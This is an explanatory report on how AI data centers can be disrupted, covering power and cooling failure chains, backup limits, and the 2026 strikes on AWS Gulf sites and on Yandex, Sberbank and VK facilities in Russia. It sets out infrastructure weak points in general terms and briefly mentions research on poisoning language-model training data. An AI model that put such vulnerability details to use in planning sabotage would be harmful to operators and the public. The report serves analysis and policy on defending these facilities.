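# Sabotage and Military Attack on AI Data Centers

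## What keeps an AI data center running and how it can be stopped

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the processors on which developers train and run artificial intelligence models, along with the electrical and cooling equipment those processors need. Most of the processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Sabotage of a data center is deliberate action, open or covert, to stop, damage or degrade the facility or its work, whether or not anything is taken. It includes kinetic attacks, which use physical force such as a drone or arson, and cyber-physical attacks, which use a computer intrusion to make pumps or breakers malfunction.

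In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. In October Ukrainian drones hit three sites of the Russian internet company Yandex. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes these strikes as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own data centers. Some strategists have proposed that rival states deter one another by threatening each other's AI training sites. The effect of such an attack or threat depends on what breaks and how soon the operator can replace it or do without it.

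### Sabotage and theft

Much of the writing on data center security is about the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A thief who copies them gains what the research institute RAND calls "the nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The thief has to reach a machine that holds the weights, copy a very large file and get it out, ideally without being noticed. Where several companies rent space in the same building, an intruder may simply walk in and plant a device, according to an article in Lawfare.

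Sabotage can require far less access than stealing model weights. Someone who cuts the power or the cooling never has to enter the building or read a file. An attacker who acts openly also has no need to avoid discovery, though a covert saboteur does, since a developer who suspects tampering will look for it. Policy groups accordingly list both dangers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* names the removal of weights and the sabotage of training runs as separate events, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* gives theft and sabotage as the main risks of doing nothing.

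Defenses against theft and sabotage overlap only partly. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes strict partitions between systems and "data diodes", links that carry information in only one direction, to keep a trained model confidential and unaltered. But a data diode can't keep servers cool if the chillers lose power. Guards and vetted staff help against both thieves and saboteurs, but the two aims conflict over how many copies of the model's weights to keep. Keeping very few copies reduces the risk of theft, while keeping several far apart makes it more likely that one will survive sabotage.

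### Electricity, from the grid to the racks

Data centers of a few megawatts (MW) can draw on the local distribution network. Sites above roughly 100 MW need a direct connection to the high-voltage transmission grid (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers*, 2026). Transformers then lower the voltage in steps. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for an association of grid engineers, describes a Google layout in which one transformer lowers the supply to between 11,000 and 15,000 volts for distribution around the building and another lowers it to about 400 volts for the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Backup generators feed in at the 11,000-to-15,000-volt level.

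An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries and converters, sits between the grid and the racks. When grid power fails, it takes over within milliseconds, according to Power Magazine, and most systems last a few minutes, though some can run for a couple of hours. Mission Critical's *What's Hiding in High-Density Deployments* estimates that the generators take up to ten seconds to start, well within the time the batteries last. The generators can then run until their fuel runs out. *Data center tier comparison*, a data sheet from the operator Flexential, gives twelve hours of generator fuel as the minimum even for the simplest class of site, and a site that can get deliveries can run longer.

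A loss of grid power alone should leave a fully backed-up site running for half a day or more. If the generators also fail, the site can run for only minutes. If only the UPS is out of order, the effect depends on the design. In standby systems, current normally bypasses the UPS, so the servers keep running until the next grid disturbance. The ten-second wait for the generators is then long enough to stop every server.

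Henry's *Large Load Risk* reports that on 22 July 2026, data centers in Virginia with a combined demand of about 3,000 MW switched to their backup supplies after a fault on a transmission line. The protective equipment shielded the computers, but the sudden drop in demand made the grid's frequency jump.

A destroyed transformer has the same immediate effect on the racks as a blackout, but the effect lasts until someone delivers and installs a replacement. That could be slow. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a prediction that China, which makes many of the generators and transformers, might quietly delay shipments in a crisis.

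### Heat, from the chips to the outside

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Ordinary data centers remove this heat by blowing cold air through the server rooms, while most new AI halls use liquid. *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System* (Schulz and Ye, 2026) describes how liquid cooling works. Coolant picks up heat at the chip and flows to a coolant distribution unit, which transfers the heat to the building's water circuit. Chillers then release it outdoors.

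The cooling chain fails faster than the electrical one. During a power cut, the UPS keeps the servers running and producing heat, but the chillers stop at once. Operators often leave the cooling machinery off the UPS to save money. In *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, Wild (2026) reports that in simulations of a total loss of mains power, temperatures passed the industry's recommended limits within seconds when the cooling equipment had no battery supply and there was no storage tank. Adding a tank of chilled water made the largest difference. In the liquid-cooled system the team studied, it kept the coolant within acceptable limits until the chillers were back. Wild's employer sells this kind of modelling, but the team checked it against a live test at a real site, and the results agreed to within 0.2°C.

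Chips that exceed their temperature limits first slow down and then switch off. DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking* quotes Vlad-Gabriel Anghel, an engineer, as saying that even a brief loss of coolant flow could do permanent damage. Automatic shutdown should make that uncommon, so a cooling failure usually causes downtime and only occasionally damages hardware.

### How AI training sites differ from cloud sites

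The largest AI data centers can use as much power as a large city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site operating in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has about 1,037 MW of computing equipment. Colossus 2 follows at about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW. San Diego, by comparison, draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch, a research group that works from satellite images and permits, expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Microsoft's planned site in Wisconsin would reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

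Power is also more concentrated in AI data centers. Air-cooled racks draw 10 to 20 kilowatts, while AI racks can exceed 100, according to the engineer Robert Sty. Displaced AI hardware therefore cannot move into just any spare hall after an attack. A hall designed for 400 racks of 10 kilowatts can take only 100 racks of 40, according to *Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments* (O'Neil, 2025), the notes of a meeting that the Uptime Institute, an industry standards body, held with data center operators. Replacing the chips may be even harder than finding a suitable hall. Yandex's three supercomputers, for example, run on American-designed processors that Russia cannot easily buy again.

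The failure of one server at a cloud site affects few of the thousands of unrelated jobs running there. In a training run, however, thousands of GPUs each compute part of every step and then exchange results, so a single failed GPU can halt the entire job, as *MoFa* (2025) explains. Such failures are routine. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the time still went to useful training because software restarted the job automatically.

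That record suggests that a saboteur who only interrupts a training run achieves little, since the developer has practiced recovering hundreds of times. But it also means that a covert saboteur could hide among many ordinary faults. The same paper cites a system of 9,600 GPUs that logged 5,948 "implicit" failures over three months. These faults gave no explicit error signal, so engineers had to infer them from odd behavior in the training.

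Operators' tolerance of interruptions has shaped what they buy. Davis (2025) argues in *AI embraces liquid cooling, but enterprise IT is slow to follow* that operators can accept losing individual machines and do without duplicate coolant pipes because training earns no revenue until the model is finished. Meier and colleagues go further, considering a UPS unnecessary at an AI site that regularly saves its progress, whereas Mohammadi and colleagues treat a UPS as a basic component.

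It is harder to establish whether generators can carry the whole load of a very large site. Meier and colleagues list backup power as a normal feature of AI data centers. The closest precedent for going without full backup is an older one from supercomputing. Uptime Institute's *HPC supercomputing and traditional enterprise IT facilities operate very differently* describes supercomputing centers that do not always have standby generators and whose batteries last just long enough for an orderly shutdown. An operator of a very large AI site might be tempted to do the same because full backup would require so many generators. A site with 1,000 MW of computing equipment needs about 1,200 MW in all, using Epoch's usual allowance for a large cloud company's cooling and other overheads. At an assumed 3 MW each, that would take 400 diesel generators, excluding spares.

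The backup equipment may also be in worse condition than its rating implies. Training makes power demand swing sharply within seconds. Malik (2026), in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reports that these swings are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems far sooner than expected. Gerber (2026), in *ESS in High-Density AI Infrastructure*, estimates that an in-rack battery used only during outages goes through the equivalent of about 7 full charge cycles in a 180-day training run, compared with 270 to 1,350 for one that also covers the job's pauses and slowdowns. He concedes that these figures could be wrong.

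### Checkpoints, redundancy and availability zones

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run's state. If a job crashes 20 minutes after its last checkpoint, the developer loses 20 minutes of computation plus the time it takes to restart. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites about 1,000 seconds just to re-establish communication among 2,048 GPUs. Saving more often reduces the loss but interrupts the computation more. O'Neil records the view that if an entire site goes down, "the model can be lost". A developer would have to start again if its only checkpoints were in the destroyed building, but not if it had kept a recent copy in another city.

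Redundancy is spare equipment that takes over when something fails. If a hall needs four chillers, engineers call four "N", five "N+1" and eight "2N". The Uptime Institute (2020) grades whole sites on this basis, from Tier I to Tier IV. Tier I sites have no spares, staff at Tier III sites can take any component out for maintenance without a shutdown, and Tier IV sites must survive a fault. By Power Magazine's figures, a Tier I site should be available 99.671% of the time, or all but about 29 hours a year. All of these grades are based on accidents, and even Tier IV covers only a single event and its consequences. A bomb could destroy a spare chiller along with the other four if they stand together.

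Cloud companies prepare for the loss of a building by dividing each region into availability zones, which are groups of one or more data centers designed to fail independently. An online shop that keeps live copies of its system in two zones stays open when one zone floods. This protection weakens if an attacker can reach several zones in the same region, and it works poorly for training AI models. Davis wrote in January 2025 that the machines in a training cluster have to be close together because they communicate so quickly. A developer could move a training run to another site only if that site had a comparable cluster free.

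### Four outcomes of an attack

Four questions allow a comparison between attacks as unlike as a drone strike and a corrupted controller.

How long did work stop? That is interruption, and the operator can usually measure it in minutes or days.

Data can remain lost even after a damaged data center is repaired. In September 2026, Amazon concluded that it could not restore data stored only at two of its damaged Gulf facilities, although most customers had resumed work in other regions using backups or data they could still copy.

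How much equipment did the attack destroy? Here the measure is the cost and, more importantly, the waiting time for replacements.

Even modest damage can make people lose trust in a data center or in what it produced. After the Gulf strikes, insurance costs rose, and the Council on Foreign Relations article argues that cloud companies cannot reasonably assure customers that the disruption will not recur. Suspected tampering can also cast doubt on a model. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research in which a nearly constant number of corrupted samples was enough to compromise a language model, however large the training set. A developer who suspected such tampering might have to discard a model that appeared to work well.

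Destroying a data hall can cost its operator thousands of times as much as briefly cutting its power. Gerber relays figures from the chief executive of Crusoe, a data center developer, who says that a data hall at a large Texas campus takes 25 MW, and that each megawatt costs $59 million to build and equip and earns $15–30 million a year. If such a hall loses power for ten minutes, its last checkpoint is 20 minutes old and the restart takes half an hour, the operator loses an hour in total, worth between $43,000 and $86,000 in revenue. If a fire or a missile destroys the hall, replacing it costs about $1.5 billion, roughly half of it for GPUs. That is more than 17,000 times the lost revenue. The chief executive has an interest in making the business look good, but the gap would remain large even if he exaggerated the revenue considerably.

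Rebuilding a hall would take months at best. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and a single hall on a prepared site should be quicker if chips and transformers are available. The loss of a hall could set back a training run much less than the financial loss suggests. The Texas campus has about 40 such halls, and a run with a checkpoint stored elsewhere could resume on the others once engineers had redistributed the work.

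## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, groups its data centers into regions, including one in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. In the early hours of 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS sites in the UAE, and another damaged a site in Bahrain when it struck nearby. The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran in February, and Iran was retaliating against Israel and Gulf states that host American forces. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute considers the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that run data centers on a very large scale.

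The damaged sites did general cloud work, such as running banking and delivery apps. The strikes are not known to have interrupted a frontier training run, the long computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. So although they are good evidence of how well data centers withstand drones and how long repairs take, they are only indirect evidence of how an attack would affect AI development.

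### The damage on 1 March

AWS first reported on its public status page that "objects" had struck a data center in the UAE and started a fire, according to CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*. Within days, the company confirmed that the objects were drones. It said the strikes had caused structural damage to its buildings and cut power to its equipment, and that firefighting had caused water damage at some sites.

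The backup power was of little use because the fire department shut off both the outside supply and the generators to fight the fire. AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026). Water used on the fire could also ruin machines that the drone and the fire had not damaged. Accounts differ on whether the water came from automatic systems or emergency crews, and AWS's phrase, "fire suppression activities", could cover either.

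In Bahrain, the drone exploded near the site, and AWS lost one availability zone there to a local power failure. Kahn (2026) explains in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that a near miss can disrupt a data center because much of the equipment it depends on, including cooling units and generators, stands in the open.

### Why a third zone was not enough

The UAE region has three availability zones, and AWS designed it to keep working if one of them failed. The strikes disabled two.

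Two zones should almost never fail together by accident. If each of three zones had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being out of service on any given day, and the zones failed independently, at least two would be out on about three days in a million, or one day in roughly 900 years. That estimate does not hold if someone can hit two zones on the same night, because the failures would not be independent.

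Customers who had prepared for the loss of one zone could also run short of capacity. If a company rented enough machines in each of the three zones to carry half of its work, it could lose one zone and still carry all of it, but losing two would leave it with only half the capacity it needed.

By Monday 2 March, AWS listed about 10 services as disrupted, 20 as degraded and another 50 as affected in some way. Customers' attempts to store or retrieve data often failed. The console and command-line tools that customers use to control their systems were also faulty, so some customers had trouble using the tools they needed to move elsewhere. Red Hat, a software company that runs services on AWS, reported on 3 March in its public incident log, *AWS Outage* (2026), that the console was working again but most of the underlying services were still offline.

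The effects quickly reached people who did not use AWS directly. Three large banks in the UAE, the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, and the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan reported disruptions.

By September the third UAE zone had problems too. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reproduces an AWS statement that lists all three zones as affected but gives no date or cause for the third.

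### Later attacks and unconfirmed claims

AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain in April, which took the whole region offline. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes the loss to another drone strike. AWS has confirmed damage to more than one zone in Bahrain, but in its September update it called the April event only a "disruption".

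Iran made larger claims in April and July. In April the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, said it had hit a data center in Dubai linked to the American software company Oracle. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to end the war, but the fighting resumed in July. On 21 July the IRGC said that several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain. *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reports that neither Amazon nor the Bahraini government commented at the time, and that nobody could independently verify the claim. Around 24 July the IRGC again said it had destroyed an Amazon data center building in Bahrain. The Greek news report *Φρουροί της Επανάστασης* (Newsit, 2026) notes that the earlier claim was still unconfirmed.

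Some later articles treat the July missile strike as fact. *Cloud není připraven na válku* (2026), on the Czech portal Volny.cz, mentions European satellite images that supposedly confirmed the extent of the damage, but it does not identify them. The strike may well have happened, but it is harder to check than the one in March, when thousands of customers saw their systems stop. By July the Bahrain region had already been offline for three months, so a missile could have destroyed a building there without causing a new outage.

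The IRGC also threatened companies that it has not hit. In late March it published a list of 18 potential targets, including large American technology companies and the Emirati AI company G42, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). That spring the IRGC named Microsoft, Oracle, Alphabet and Nvidia and accused them of contributing to attacks on Iran. Tom's Hardware reports no claim of a strike on Microsoft, Alphabet or Nvidia.

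In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a large AI campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi and that OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate. The video included a map purporting to show the campus's location, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the location, which had not been public, was correct. The campus would be at some risk even if Iran had no interest in AI, because it is near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran had already attacked.

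### Recovery and the data that AWS could not restore

AWS warned from the start that recovery would be slow because the damage was physical. It advised customers to move their workloads to other regions, restore them from backups held elsewhere and direct traffic away from the Gulf. On 4 March it began sending updates directly to affected customers instead of relying on its public page, so there is less public information about the following months.

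Most customers in Bahrain moved after the first zone failed in March and before the second failed in April. Having several weeks to move probably saved a good deal of data. According to Volny.cz, AWS suspended billing in the affected regions and had issued $150 million in credits by the end of April, though the portal gives no source for the figure.

The sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). On 15 September, AWS published an update for each region and announced that some of the data could not be recovered.

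News reports differ on which sites lost data, largely because they use "facility", "zone" and "region" interchangeably. The Council on Foreign Relations article refers to two facilities. Tangermann refers more loosely to data centers in both countries, which could suggest that all data stored in the UAE region was lost. Tom's Hardware amended its article to clarify that repairs in the UAE were continuing.

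According to the AWS updates quoted in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026), AWS could not restore anything that customers had stored only in the Bahrain region, whichever zone it was in. In the UAE, the loss was limited to data that customers had stored only in one zone, mec1-az2. AWS was still trying to recover data from the other two zones and from the systems that all three shared. The number of buildings that lost data cannot be determined from either update, because a zone can contain several data centers.

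The UAE zone that permanently lost data is also where AWS first reported the fire. The other zone that the strikes disabled, mec1-az3, was still under repair in September. This suggests that fire and water did more lasting harm to the data than the loss of power, although AWS has not published the cause of the data loss for each zone.

The usual advice for surviving an accident is to keep copies of data in two zones, but a Bahraini company that had done so could still lose both when the damage spread to a second zone. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters story, quotes AWS as saying that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". A company with a recent backup in Europe would have lost some time and perhaps a few hours of records.

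AWS says it is replacing the affected infrastructure in the UAE and will report on progress "in the coming months". It has promised only a further update on Bahrain in early 2027. Even if AWS announced a full reopening then, the Bahrain region would have been offline for at least eight months.

### Iran's stated reasons

The IRGC claimed that Iran attacked the Bahrain site because AWS hosted US military work there. The Iranian news agency Fars said the purpose was to "identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. AWS declined to comment. Both explanations concern Bahrain, where the drone hit near the site, and don't account for the direct hits in the UAE.

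Kahn reports that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including intelligence tasks that use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Several news organizations reported that American forces used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran. But AWS has data centers in many countries, and these reports don't show that the military's work ran in Bahrain.

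The best available evidence suggests that the US military's most sensitive computing was not in the Gulf data centers. Sean Gorman, the head of a technology company and a contractor for the US Air Force, said that the military keeps data at its Impact Levels 4 and 5, two of its categories for sensitive information, in facilities inside the United States. He conceded that the strikes might have affected contractors' data and other data with no operational use, so his account does not rule out some military connection. Gorman does not speak for the Pentagon, and Kahn wrote on 9 March that it was not known whether the strikes had affected any American military computing.

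Iran's explanation changed in July. The IRGC presented the missile strike of 21 July as a response to American air strikes on the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, which it called a non-military facility, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*. This argument for reprisal would apply to any valuable American property in the region. A few days later the IRGC returned to its first argument and said that the site was important in gathering intelligence for the US military. Other operators could try to avoid attacks based on military use by refusing military customers, but they could do little to avoid reprisals. A data center's actual use also helps determine whether an attack on it is lawful under the law of war.

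### Investment in the Gulf after the strikes

The Gulf states had spent years presenting themselves as a safe place to build data centers, with cheap energy and plenty of money. The strikes damaged that reputation but have not stopped construction. Tahir Gok, an independent consultant, and other analysts told EnterpriseAM that work had generally continued on more than $100 billion of major AI projects, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. Gok attributes many of the delays to a worldwide shortage of equipment. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz caused others, so the war has slowed some projects that were not attacked.

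New commitments are a better test of confidence than work already under way, because a developer that has half built a campus has a strong reason to finish it. Here the evidence is mixed. In September Microsoft announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in technology in the Gulf by 2030, but only $2 billion of that was new. Amazon plans to provide up to 50 MW of capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028. Gok said that several international developers had told him their boards were now more cautious about investing further in the Middle East. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace also believes that many companies are waiting to see what happens, though he already opposed building American AI data centers in the region before the war.

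The clearest change is to the UAE's largest project, a 5-gigawatt AI campus that the government announced in 2025 for a single site of 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials were revising the plan, and four of them said it would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are also considering air defenses and underground halls, according to the 11 September report, which The Straits Times carried as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a decision or how much the changes would cost.

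Stargate UAE is the first phase of that project, with a planned capacity of 1 GW and a cost of about $30 billion. The sources expected it to go ahead on its original site with some added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned, but that the details were under continuous review. Its data center division told Bloomberg that the first 200 MW would be ready in the last quarter of 2026.

Iranian media have presented the revision as a victory. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) cites the Reuters report but describes the UAE as abandoning the single campus, while Reuters described a plan still under discussion. Its headline also omits the continuing phase. Still, the UAE had planned to put 5 GW in one place and is now considering paying more to spread most of it out. Officials began that review soon after Iran started firing on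 the Gulf.

The war's effect on OpenAI's position is less clear. The company was expected to take 1 GW, which is 20% of the full 5 GW and as much as the whole first phase. In September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease. But it had announced its part in the project in May 2025, and had already gone more than nine months without a lease when the first drone struck. Commercial doubts could also explain the wait. Gok warns against treating the war as the main influence on the region's AI plans, because foreign companies are also unsure whether there will be enough customers. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress with the UAE.

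Iran renewed its threats in October, when its security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Later that month the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" that would punish those who helped AI companies involved in attacks on Iran. He told governments, funds and companies in the region not to give such firms finance, equity, land or energy. Iran has not explained how the authority would work, but it might not need to do much to deter investment. If investors already doubt that a Gulf site will find enough tenants, a small added risk of losing the building could be enough to make them invest elsewhere.

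The large companies had not withdrawn by November. Google, Microsoft and Oracle were represented at an industry conference in Abu Dhabi on 17 November, and an AWS executive gave the keynote, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). On 2 November OpenAI had announced a partnership with G42 and the state oil company ADNOC. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a plan to use OpenAI's models in managing oil production. The agreement is weak evidence that OpenAI will sign the lease, because OpenAI can sell software to ADNOC without renting a server hall in Abu Dhabi.

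## Ukraine's strikes on Yandex and Sberbank, and Russia's on Ukrainian data centers

In September 2026, more than four years into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia began a series of strikes on data centers in Kyiv. Ukraine struck back in October. Its drones hit five Russian data centers in less than two weeks, according to CNews' *Украинские БПЛА ударили по дата-центру VK. Склад Ozon тоже атакован* (2026). Three belonged to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company; one to Sberbank, the country's largest bank; and one to VK, which runs the social network VKontakte.

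Two of the Yandex sites housed the company's three supercomputers, which it used to train its language model, YandexGPT. These strikes are therefore the closest evidence yet of what a military attack does to AI computing, since the Amazon sites in the Gulf did general cloud work. The evidence is still thin because the companies have disclosed little about the damage, and outside experts have had to judge it from a distance.

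### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers

On 23 September a Russian strike damaged a data center in Kyiv that held equipment belonging to UTELS, an internet provider. About 100,000 households in and around the city lost their connection, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*. Another strike destroyed the data center of MiroHost, which hosts websites and registers domain names. MiroHost's president, Oleksandr Olshansky, says this happened on 23 September, while The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages* (2026) dates it to the night before 24 September.

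Two strikes on consecutive days then disabled a data center of the hosting company Cosmonova. The television channel Novyny.Live suspended its broadcasts, and the video players on the public broadcaster's website stopped working. On 27 September, Russian forces struck a Kyiv data center twice in one morning. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the attack injured three people, including two children, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children* (2026).

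By early October, Russia had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. Anatolii Frolenkov, who represents a Ukrainian internet exchange, told The Kyiv Independent that Russia had been attacking this infrastructure systematically since September. He still thought it would be extremely difficult to cut off the whole country.

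In late November, Russian drones hit the server rooms of MKM Telecom, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. CNews, citing Russia's defense ministry, reported that drones also hit a data center in the city of Dnipro on the night of 2 December. The ministry did not disclose the extent of the damage.

### Ukrainian strikes on Russian data centers

The five Russian operators' sites fared very differently by their owners' accounts.

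| Date (October 2026) | Site | Owner | Effect, according to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Whole site stopped after a fire |
| 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | Several modules completely disabled |
| 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | Whole site stopped |
| 14 | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank | All services normal |
| 18 | Near St. Petersburg | VK | All services normal |

Yandex had called the Kaluga site its most powerful in Russia. Its design capacity was 63 MW, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*. That is less than a tenth of the computing capacity of the largest American AI sites. Reuters described Balakovo as Russia's biggest data center in a report that the American broadcaster KSL carried as *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*.

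### Each side's reasons, and whether AI was the aim

Russia justifies its strikes by saying that the data centers served Ukraine's military. When it hit a Kyiv site belonging to the company De Novo, its defense ministry said the site stored, processed and transmitted information for Ukraine's armed forces, according to *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The ministry also said that a bank's data center handled intelligence and that the one in Dnipro handled satellite images. The ministry did not mention AI in any of these justifications. Its claims are hard to check because a commercial data center can serve very different customers from one building. The Kyiv strikes, for example, also took two file-sharing sites offline.

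Ukraine's stated reason is retaliation. Zelensky did not explicitly claim the attack on Sasovo, but on the same day he said, "We always respond in mirror-like fashion," and pointed to Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centers. The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* quotes him as adding that he could not share all the details. According to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, Politico reported that the strikes also had a military purpose, to disrupt planning and communications.

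Reuters, not the Ukrainian government, described the attacks as apparently aimed at Russia's AI ambitions. The choice of sites gives this reading some support. Within four days, Ukraine hit both sites where Yandex kept its supercomputers. It then hit Balakovo, where Sberbank plans to start up in 2027 what Russian state media called the country's largest supercomputer.

But each of these choices has other explanations. The three Yandex sites were the company's only large data centers outside the Moscow region, so Ukraine may have chosen them because they were easier to reach. The Sasovo data center stands on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool maker that supplies the Russian defense industry and is under British sanctions. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* notes that either or both could have been the target. VK is mainly a social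 media company. In the same months, Ukraine was also attacking refineries and online retailers' warehouses, so data centers fit into a broader campaign against the Russian economy. AI may have been one reason for choosing these targets, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it was the main one.

### Yandex's three supercomputers

The supercomputers are called Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, after Russian and Soviet scientists. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were in Sasovo, and Galushkin was in Vladimir. According to a source that CNews cites, Yandex can run each of them without the others because they are not parts of a single cluster.

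All three use Nvidia's A100, a chip released in 2020. Chervonenkis reached 21.53 petaflops, or 21.53 million billion operations a second, on a standard test of calculating speed. That placed it 19th in November 2021 on the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers based on results their owners submit. By June 2026 it had fallen to 101st, with Galushkin at 134th and Lyapunov at 161st.

These machines are much smaller than the clusters that American companies use to train their leading models. When Yandex announced them in 2021, Sergei Abramov of the Russian Academy of Sciences told Vedomosti, a Russian business newspaper, that Chervonenkis might have cost $7–10 million. A single 25 MW hall at the Texas campus mentioned earlier costs about $1.5 billion to build and equip, at least 150 times as much. The strikes are evidence of what drones and fire can do to AI hardware, but they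 did not interrupt a frontier training run.

### Smoke, soot and outside air

Four days after the last strike on Yandex, the Russian science publication T-invariant published interviews with four computing specialists who were convinced that the company's computing capacity had been seriously damaged. Meduza published an English version, *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026).

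Their argument concerns Yandex's use of direct free cooling, in which fans draw outdoor air into the data center, filter it and blow it past the racks. This saves electricity by reducing the load on chillers. During a fire, however, the fans can also draw in smoke, which may damage machines the flames never reach. How much smoke gets through depends partly on the condition of the filters.

Soot can short-circuit a server because it contains carbon, which conducts electricity, and a few particles can bridge the narrow gaps between the metal tracks on a circuit board. The short circuit can burn out the board. Other products of combustion corrode the tracks and connectors more slowly, so a server that still works after a fire could fail later.

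Liquid-cooled parts should survive a fire better, because coolant in a closed loop does not carry smoke. Yandex said in the summer of 2026 that it was starting to add liquid cooling to its existing halls, but the specialists doubted that it had finished. They estimated that cleaning the servers might take up to six months. Replacing destroyed A100s could take years, according to a summary in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026).

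This account of how smoke damages servers is plausible, but the specialists inferred the damage from the cooling design and the fires. Kommersant reports that on 26 October, in its first comment on the supercomputers since the strikes, Yandex said all three were undamaged and that it had already moved them to new locations. Yandex also said they would soon be running again, but gave no date.

Yandex has good reasons to play down the damage, including protecting its share price and not telling Ukraine how well the strikes worked. Its statement is also compatible with some of what the specialists said, since machines that only needed cleaning might count as "undamaged" in a press release. But moving three supercomputers within about two weeks would make little sense if their chips were ruined. Most of the hardware probably survived, although nobody outside the company has been able to confirm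 this. Some later coverage did not take the denial into account. *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (Udinmwen, 2026) still appeared in mid-November under a headline that described the supercomputers as damaged.

Yandex has disclosed more about the rest of its equipment. It has acknowledged damage to part of its infrastructure and said that "critical damage to equipment" caused the permanent loss of some customer data. It has not published how many servers it lost, which sites the lost data came from or how many customers were affected. As of 14 October, Sberbank had not said whether the strike on Balakovo damaged any AI hardware.

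### Capacity and services lost

The sites Ukraine hit accounted for about 11% of Russia's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Kommersant puts Yandex's loss at 115 MW. If both figures cover the same sites, Russia's data centers had a total capacity of about 1,050 MW, roughly as much as Amazon's New Carlisle site alone. The 115 MW may overstate the physical damage, because Yandex said only some of the modules in Kaluga had stopped working.

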